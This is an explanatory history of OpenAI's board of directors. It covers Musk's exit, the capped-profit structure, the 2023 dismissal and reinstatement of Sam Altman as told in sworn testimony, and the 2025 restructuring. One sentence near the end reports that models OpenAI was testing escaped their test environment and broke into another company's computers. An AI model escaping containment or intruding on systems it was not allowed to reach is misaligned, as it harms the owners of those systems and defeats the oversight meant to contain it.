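OpenAI's position on the nonprofit is weaker. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (by "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation). He added that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. OpenAI replies that these notes show Brockman deciding not to make a promise he might break. Zilis, who had spoken to everyone involved, conceded under cross-examination that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The jury did not have to choose between the accounts because it found that Musk had sued too late.

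### Musk leaves

After the talks failed, Musk argued that OpenAI should join Tesla. The others refused. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure relative to Google" and called its board situation "very weak". He wanted far more donations and "highly credible people" as directors. Brockman replied with six candidates, whose names OpenAI has redacted.

Musk left on 20 February instead of helping to rebuild the board. OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to potential conflicts of interest, since Tesla was also developing AI. Journalists later reported that he had proposed taking over OpenAI and that the others had refused. The emails are consistent with both explanations. More than a month later, Zilis had to remind Musk that he was technically still a director, and suggested that he send Altman a one-line resignation.

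Altman testified that Musk's departure lifted the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" style, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said that people worried about where the money would come from and whether Musk would take revenge. Each director had one vote, so Musk's only strong leverage over the board was his funding. Once he withdrew it, the others were free to look for money elsewhere.

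### The 2019 cap on profits

OpenAI considered selling digital tokens to the public, but Musk opposed the idea before he left, and several people on the safety team had concerns. By March 2018 Altman was working on an investment with a fixed maximum return. A year later OpenAI created OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk on 6 March 2019 describes how the structure worked.

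Investors and employees became limited partners with a claim on the profits, but the nonprofit's board controlled the company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter, a 2018 statement of its principles, came first, even if they lost their entire stake.

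The 100-fold cap on returns would have kept a few investors from owning the proceeds of AGI, but that was a very distant problem. An investor whose stake has doubled has almost as much reason to want rapid growth with the cap as without it. In the meantime, the directors had to guard against that pressure for growth.

Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and staff. The draft did not specify what else counted as a conflict. Releasing a lucrative but risky model could plausibly have qualified, which would have left the decision to directors who would not gain financially from it.

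The draft announcement named eight directors, so at most three could have held stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees. The draft listed Reid Hoffman as both a director and an investor. If the investment was his own, the second rule would have barred him from voting on payouts.

Under these rules, a director's independence depended on his stake in OpenAI, not on whether he was an executive. Altman was chief executive, but he told Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity, so he could apparently vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. At the trial, he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator. The rules also did not cover investments in other companies. Zilis testified that the board once considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. The two men disclosed their interests and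 did not vote. She still found the proposal "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale.

Altman told Musk that the structure also let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it. *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (Allyn, 2023) notes that Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. The board had enormous power on paper, but cancelling the equity would have made it very hard to find new investors.

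### Who served, and what they are known to have thought

Most dates in this table come from Loeber's reconstruction. The last column contains only views that the directors expressed themselves or that the emails attribute to them. A dash means that neither the published emails nor the reported testimony covers the person's views on AI, though the person may have had some.

| Director | On the board | Background | Recorded views on AI |
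|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | December 2015 onwards | Head of Y Combinator, later OpenAI's chief executive | Thought in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI development |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 to February 2018 | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | Urged caution in 2016, and wanted no single company or person to control AI |
| Chris Clark | By end of 2016; left by end of 2018 | OpenAI's first chief operating officer | – |
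| Jonathan Levy | 2016, if at all | OpenAI's secretary and treasurer | – |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 to autumn 2021 | Executive director of Open Philanthropy | Planned to argue for alignment research and policy analysis; disliked the 2017 for-profit plan, according to Zilis |
| Greg Brockman | By end of 2017 onwards | OpenAI co-founder and executive | Wanted more work on safety in 2018, and opposed a race: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" |
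| Ilya Sutskever | By end of 2017 onwards | OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist, formerly at Google | Thought in 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to powerful AI |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 to early 2023 | LinkedIn co-founder and venture capitalist | – |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 onwards | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | – |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 to November 2019 | Formerly at a venture capital firm; later led robotics projects at Google | – |
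| Tasha McCauley | By end of 2018 onwards | Technology entrepreneur | – |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 to March 2023 | AI investor who also worked at three of Musk's companies | Testified that she joined because she wanted AGI to benefit humanity |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 to July 2023 | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | – |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 onwards | Director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | – |

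Even some of the dates are uncertain, so an outsider could not reliably tell who was supervising the nonprofit. Zilis testified that she joined in 2020, but Loeber found her on a list of directors that OpenAI published in March 2019, and an article reposted by AIPressRoom also gives 2019. OpenAI's website still named Yoon on the day the list was published, as did its tax filing for the end of that year. Loeber could find no source for when or how McCauley joined.

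Several newer directors had ties to someone who had already left. Zilis had turned down a seat in 2018 because she expected to have to step down if it conflicted with her work for Musk. She testified that around this time she asked Musk whether to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing", and he said yes. She later joined the board. In July 2022 she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children, after a news outlet warned her that it would report this. The board considered this and let her stay. She said she did not discuss her board work with Musk, but OpenAI's lawyer told reporters that she had passed him information after he left.

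Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and joined the board around the time Karnofsky left. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose her as his successor and called the seat "bought-and-paid-for". A commenter on the timeline pointed out that the arrangement with Open Philanthropy had lasted only three years. By 2021 Karnofsky could have recommended a candidate, but the board would still have had to elect her. Loeber also objected that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and predicted that they would vote together. Like Fan and Nguyen's criticism of the board, this objection is based on affiliations, not on how anyone voted.

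Karnofsky resigned because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother. Before leaving to form Anthropic, a senior scientist and other researchers asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, according to a New York Times report that Willison summarised in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. If the report is right, Karnofsky was a director when a group with close ties to his family tried to remove the chief executive.

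### Three departures and no replacements

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner and Zilis. Hoffman left first, announcing in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI with DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. His LinkedIn profile dates the departure to January. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* reported that Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people that the company was largely meant to help Suleyman. The commenter on Loeber's timeline, citing Semafor, went further and wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out.

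Zilis resigned on 23 March, the month Musk started his own AI company, xAI. Her relationship with Musk had not disqualified her in 2022, when he had no AI lab competing directly with OpenAI. Hurd left on 13 July to run for president. American charities may not take part in political campaigns, so he could hardly have stayed. He dropped out of the race in October.

OpenAI's board lost Musk, Karnofsky, Hoffman and Zilis because of competing AI projects, and DeepMind's ethics board lost members for the same reason. But D'Angelo kept his seat on OpenAI's board while developing Poe, a chat platform that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with its products. Loeber thought D'Angelo's conflict was more direct than Hoffman's.

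After Musk resigned in 2018, the board took about two months to appoint D'Angelo. In 2023 it appointed nobody. According to Willison's summary of a New York Times report, board members had been in disputes for more than a year, including over who should replace the directors who had left. Semafor's sources said Altman had been trying to add people to the board.

One explanation is that the six remaining directors could split evenly. Three were OpenAI executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever), and three were not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). If they divided along that line, neither group could elect anyone without a vote from the other. The first new director would have broken the tie and could have helped choose the next one, so a single appointment might have settled control of the board for years. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that both sides understood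 this and could not agree because of it.

This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that each group voted together. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before he and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman that November. If he had sided with them on appointments, the four of them could have outvoted Altman and filled the empty seats. Perhaps he had not yet made up his mind, or did not want an open fight. The directors may also have disagreed about particular candidates, as boards often do.

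The vacancies affected every other decision too. With all nine directors present, a majority had required five votes. With six it required four.

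## The November 2023 vote to dismiss Sam Altman, and its reversal

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. The directors explained very little at the time. Most of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which nearly everyone involved gave sworn testimony in 2025 or 2026.

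### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the process that led to the vote. Helen Toner testified at trial that he came to her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The two had not talked often that year. Sutskever also spoke to Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, the other two directors who did not work at OpenAI. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots.

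Ilya Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. At the trial he confirmed that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, Newsday (2026) reported. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyer asked him what action he had thought appropriate, and he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A second memo criticised Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chair of its board.

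Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Her complaints dated back to at least September 2022, when she wrote a list of them and apparently gave it to Altman, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. She objected to constant panic and shifting priorities. She also wrote that OpenAI's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how it got there. A filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath (2026) quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, suggests that the figure came from Microsoft, which had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion of investment. Murati spoke directly to the outside directors in 2023, and Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision.

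The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. It included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He also did not interview the colleagues the memo named as witnesses, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

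Murati later repeated some of the main charges under oath. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). But in November 2023 the directors were relying on a witness who had not agreed to support them in public.

### Four votes out of six

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but said it had not seemed feasible. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he had been waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." Several directors left in quick succession, which changed the number of votes needed for a majority of the whole board.

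| Period in 2023 | Directors | Majority of all directors | Are four votes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Reid Hoffman left | 9 | 5 | No |
| Until Shivon Zilis left on 23 March | 8 | 5 | No |
| Until Will Hurd left on 13 July | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| From 13 July | 6 | 4 | Yes |

Four votes were therefore enough from late March. Hurd's departure in July did not lower the threshold, though it removed a director who might have sided with Altman. On the earlier, larger board, Sutskever and the three outside directors would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Zilis might conceivably have joined them, since she testified that she had complained internally about how Altman handled ChatGPT's launch, but she also sent him a supportive text after his dismissal.

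OpenAI's earliest bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, set the quorum at a majority of the directors in office and let a majority of those present decide. They appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. Under these rules, if two of nine directors had missed a meeting, four votes would have been enough to pass a motion. But a special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman, and any written consent by the board had to be unanimous.

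The same bylaws made each director a "member" of the nonprofit, a position somewhat like that of a shareholder. A majority of all the members could remove a director by signing a written consent, with or without a reason, and without notice or a meeting. With six directors, that meant four signatures.

Dismissing the chief executive was a separate decision for the board. The four probably removed Altman and Brockman as directors first. As the only remaining directors, they could then have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This would fit Field's description of a document that the four "unanimously signed" on 16 November, the day before Altman heard about it.

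OpenAI must have amended these bylaws by 2023, because they allowed at most seven directors and the board had grown to nine. The basic threshold seems to have stayed the same. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Under the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in December 2015, the nonprofit had no members, which is hard to reconcile with the bylaws. Altman might have used this inconsistency in court, but he got his job back without suing.

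### The disputes over D'Angelo and Toner

The outside directors also had reasons to think that Altman was trying to change the board's balance. In April 2023, when the board had seven members, he emailed them to suggest that D'Angelo step down because his conflict of interest over Poe, his company's chat product, had grown too large.

Toner found this surprising. In testimony that Heath quotes, she said the directors had already agreed that nobody closely involved with a company that trained its own competing advanced language models should serve. That would have ruled out Hoffman but not D'Angelo, whose company only used other firms' models. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director confused the staff. Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo first, and the proposal lapsed. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman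 wanted him out because he had become a more active director. If he had gone, six directors would have remained, and she and McCauley would have needed two more votes from among Hurd and the three executives for a majority.

The second dispute was over Toner, who in October 2023 published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he told Altman at one point that he supported removing her or asking her to leave. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman could have provided three of the six votes, but they needed a fourth from D'Angelo or McCauley to remove her.

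McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. If other directors had believed him, they would have thought the fourth vote to remove Toner already existed. The outside directors instead compared their accounts, and McCauley listed the episode among the reasons for dismissing Altman.

In the comment that Willison quotes, Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. On a board of five, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley. But Sutskever wanted Altman gone, and with his vote the other side would have won by three to two. Altman evidently did not know that Sutskever opposed him, and the outside directors could not have been sure that Sutskever would stay on their side. Losing Toner would have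 left them with no vote to spare, which gave them a good reason to act quickly.

### From Friday to Wednesday

At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. Within half an hour, Sutskever had told Brockman that he was being removed as chair and from the board. OpenAI publicly announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named Murati as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had almost no warning. Brockman and three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, resigned from the company that day.

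OpenAI's other executives demanded evidence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's account, mentions that they gave the board a 30-minute ultimatum. According to Sutskever, the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer that week was "definitely 'No'".

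By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return, and The Verge reported that they had agreed in principle to resign. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's office to negotiate, and Murati set about rehiring both of them. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. They also announced that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman.

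Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In the middle of the night he asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied that they were "very bad". She told him the directors had explained all their reasons to her. He asked why, in that case, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. About 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. Murati signed it first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

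The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got their board seats back. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers. This was a compromise, because Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to go.

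### The approach to Anthropic

During the same weekend, the directors considered putting a rival's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. He recalled that the people from Anthropic were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. According to reports at the time, Dario Amodei turned the idea down.

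Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. This account comes only from Sutskever's memory of a call almost two years earlier, and he had disagreed with the rest of the board about the proposal. OpenAI's lawyer also used the deposition to link Toner to Anthropic through her former employer, Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei.

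The approach suggests that some directors would have been comfortable with leaders known for caution. It is much weaker evidence that they dismissed Altman to install such leaders. They held the call after the dismissal, when they urgently needed someone to run the company, and they then appointed Shear, who had no connection with Anthropic. If they had planned the merger, they would presumably have discovered the practical obstacles before Friday.

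### How three directors lost control of a board of four

After the dismissal the board consisted of Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. When Sutskever changed sides on Monday, the other three still had a majority and, under the 2016 bylaws, a quorum. They could no longer act by unanimous written consent, but they could have met, kept Shear in his post and even removed Sutskever. Investors could not vote them out. Confino (2023) explained during the crisis that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but could not tell the board what to do.

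The directors' difficulty was that nearly all of OpenAI's staff could leave together. Microsoft was offering jobs to all of them. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. According to the filing that Heath quotes, Microsoft's 2023 agreement also gave it broad rights to everything OpenAI developed during the contract, except AGI. The staff could therefore have carried on with much the same work under Altman, on the same computers, at an ordinary company. Zilis testified that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described his company as "below them, above them, around them", and that she found this terrifying.

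The possibility that OpenAI's researchers would move to Microsoft also weakened the argument that letting OpenAI collapse could serve its mission. The directors' duty was to that mission, so they could in principle have let the company fail. Toner's answer to the executives would have been easier to defend if OpenAI's research had stopped. At Microsoft, however, the researchers would have continued their work without any supervision from the nonprofit. The directors therefore had a mission-based reason to compromise as well as a commercial one.

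Employees stood to lose a lot of money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft was considering how to compensate employees who moved there. In a message to Altman and Nadella, Lightcap estimated that paying for the employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. An offer on that scale would have greatly reduced what employees lost if they carried out their threat to leave.

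Still, money does not explain every signature. More than 90% of the staff joined the revolt, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Many of them had learned of the dismissal from a short public statement. They knew Altman, and few would have known the outside directors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup"; the board had no comparable campaign.

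Some people who signed the employee letter had doubts about Altman. Sutskever told the court that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He was then one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control. His shares were worth about $4 billion, but he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them. Since only about 20 employees did not sign, most of OpenAI's safety staff almost certainly did, and some may have had the same reason as Sutskever. Rosie Campbell, a safety employee, later testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

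The board's silence made its position worse. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner said Murati could have prevented much of this. According to Toner, Murati said she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not seem to understand that she had a pivotal part in doing so. Toner also said that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out, and that she did not tell her team how much she had contributed to the decision.

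The directors who voted to dismiss Altman had kept their plan secret because they expected him to stop it if he found out. As a result, they had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the news, or written a convincing statement. They could hardly publish their best evidence without exposing the two executives who had supplied it, both of whom changed sides within days. Sutskever later said that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

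In a December 2023 interview, Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to try to make her bring Altman back (Fortune, 2023).

### Safety, speed and candour

The sworn testimony supports a somewhat different explanation for the dismissal than early coverage did, which often treated it as a fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to sell it. The timing seemed to fit that account because Altman had announced new products at OpenAI's developer conference eleven days earlier.

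McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not tell them that OpenAI had released a test version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its launch.
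- He misrepresented her views on whether Toner should leave.
- He claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the safety board's review.

The safety board was a joint OpenAI-Microsoft committee that reviewed models before release. Toner later learned that it had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

All but one of these incidents involved safety or a product release, but in most of them McCauley complained that Altman had told the board something false or told it nothing. She could object to a false statement about GPT-4 Turbo's review without believing the model was dangerous. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". The Daily Journal reported that Toner described this as part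 of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

The dispute over appointing a safety expert to the board comes closest to a disagreement about OpenAI's direction. The board considered four AI safety specialists, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds instead, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. Both sides knew that a new director could change later decisions about releases. But boards normally disagree about appointments, and this dispute would have been a weak reason to dismiss a chief executive whom the directors otherwise trusted.

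Other complaints had little to do with AI safety. D'Angelo heard at a dinner that people were asking about OpenAI's fund for investing in start-ups. When he followed this up, the board learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner objected that Altman had not disclosed this while sitting as a supposedly independent director, which to her meant one with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also testified that Altman had suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board afterwards. He dropped the idea when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

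Sutskever had personal grievances against Altman, who had reduced his role in October 2023. Part of Sutskever's memo concerned conflicting things that Altman had allegedly told him and Pachocki about how the company would run. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". Shear, whom the directors chose to replace Altman, said that he had their support to commercialise OpenAI's models. It would have been strange for the directors to appoint him on those terms if they had mainly wanted to slow the company down.

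When Altman asked Murati whether to send the employees' letter, she replied that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". This was her late-night paraphrase of other people's views. If her paraphrase is accurate, the directors were worried about what Altman might do with a much more powerful system, regardless of what they thought of GPT-4 Turbo.

Safety and candour are hard to separate completely, because the directors depended on Altman to tell them whether anyone had reviewed a model. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. Schizer argued that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was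 assuming that their version of the facts was true, but the principle seems right, and it applies equally to a board that wants to release models quickly. The evidence suggests that the vote was about whether the board could supervise Altman, and that safety was a large part of why this mattered to some of the directors.

When Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He told the jury that he considered himself honest and trustworthy. The verdict was based on the timing of Musk's lawsuit, so it did not settle whose account was true. The four witnesses broadly agree with one another, but they are not entirely independent, because Sutskever's evidence came largely from Murati and both had helped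 to persuade the outside directors.

WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers hired, conducted the only formal inquiry into the dismissal. It found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if another reasonable board could have kept him. WilmerHale also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or speed, which is close to what Toner said under oath two years later.

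It is hard to judge how thorough the review was. McCauley doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor himself had raised his many connections to Altman as a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever said he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. Zilis complained that the firm never told the public what had really happened. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Altman recalled that the new directors had been briefed orally on the details, but a person involved disputed this.

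## OpenAI's board since 2023

Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023 under a settlement that left the company with three directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. The previous board had gone most of that year without agreeing on a single new member, but the new one had added four by March 2024, including Altman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists the seven directors at that point, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) dates several of the later arrivals.

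| Date | Joined | Left | Background of new directors | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; former US treasury secretary | 3 |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Sam Altman (returning) | – | Cancer doctor and former head of the Gates Foundation; former general counsel of Sony; chief executive of the delivery company Instacart; OpenAI's chief executive | 7 |
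| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | – | Retired general who led the National Security Agency | 8 |
| By September 2024 | Zico Kolter | – | AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | – | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | 10 |
| By June 2026 | – | Larry Summers, Fidji Simo | – | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | – | Chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY | 10 |
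| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | – | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser | 11 |

The last column counts the directors of the nonprofit. OpenAI's commercial company has also had a board since October 2025, and all of the nonprofit's current directors except Kolter and Christiano are voting members of it. The OpenAI Foundation's list of announcements includes no board appointment after Christiano's.

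For at least its first six months, the new board had nobody whose main work was AI safety, although the old directors had argued with Altman about this gap. Nakasone brought experience in computer security. Kolter, who runs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, was the first safety specialist, and OpenAI emphasised his work on alignment and making AI models robust.

Most of the directors who joined after him came from finance. OpenAI would need a great deal of money for data centres, and it listed infrastructure investment among Ogunlesi's strengths. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Vélez and Vince joined both boards the next month. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted their appointments as preparation for public investors. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and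 AI policy advocates that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, both men run companies that are OpenAI customers prominent enough to feature on its website.

On 21 July 2026, the day it announced the two bankers, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's computers. Christiano joined the board seven weeks later. He was one of the four safety specialists the old board had considered but not appointed before it dismissed Altman.

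By December 2026, three of the eleven directors came from finance, three had run technology companies and two came from AI safety. The other three were a doctor, a lawyer and a general. The group was much broader than the six directors who fell out in 2023, but neither safety specialist had a vote on the company's board because of the restructuring agreement between OpenAI and two state attorneys general.

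### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have become a charity working on health care, education and science, with no more say over the corporation than any other minority shareholder.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She hired Moelis & Company as a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general. Under the final plan, which took effect on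 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

The Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All now own ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The Foundation therefore gave up its claim to profits above the old caps, which could have been worth far more than 26% if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. It also lost the right to decide what happens to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialise it.

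In return, the Foundation got a stake it can sell to pay for grants. It also got a warrant, a right to receive more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the link between the company's success and the charity's income as an advantage. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats the warrant as a danger, because it could make the Foundation's directors favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The danger may be modest, because the nonprofit also stood to gain from enormous growth under the old profit caps, and a disaster during those 15 years could make the warrant worthless.

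The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it alone the right to appoint the company's directors. This control doesn't depend on its 26% stake, so OpenAI can sell new shares to investors, and the Foundation can sell part of that stake, without changing who picks the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that can vote on directors.

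The Foundation can remove any director, but the company's shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. At the closing, shareholders other than the Foundation held about 74% of the stock. If every share carries one vote, about nine in ten of their votes would be needed to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. They could then remove three directors a year from today's board of nine. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove directors they considered too cautious but could not install their own.

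### The attorneys general's conditions

Each attorney general agreed not to object in exchange for a list of commitments. California's list is in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's is largely the same.

The most unusual commitment, in paragraph 8 of California's agreement, is that OpenAI Group's charter must require its board to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The board of a public benefit corporation usually balances several interests, but on these issues OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If a director argued for releasing a model of doubtful safety because a competitor was taking OpenAI's customers, the others would have to disregard the argument.

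However, the rule does not require anyone to be cautious. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director may sincerely believe that gradual release, or a richer OpenAI, serves it best. Directors can therefore still bring commercial reasons into the discussion as arguments about the mission, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart.

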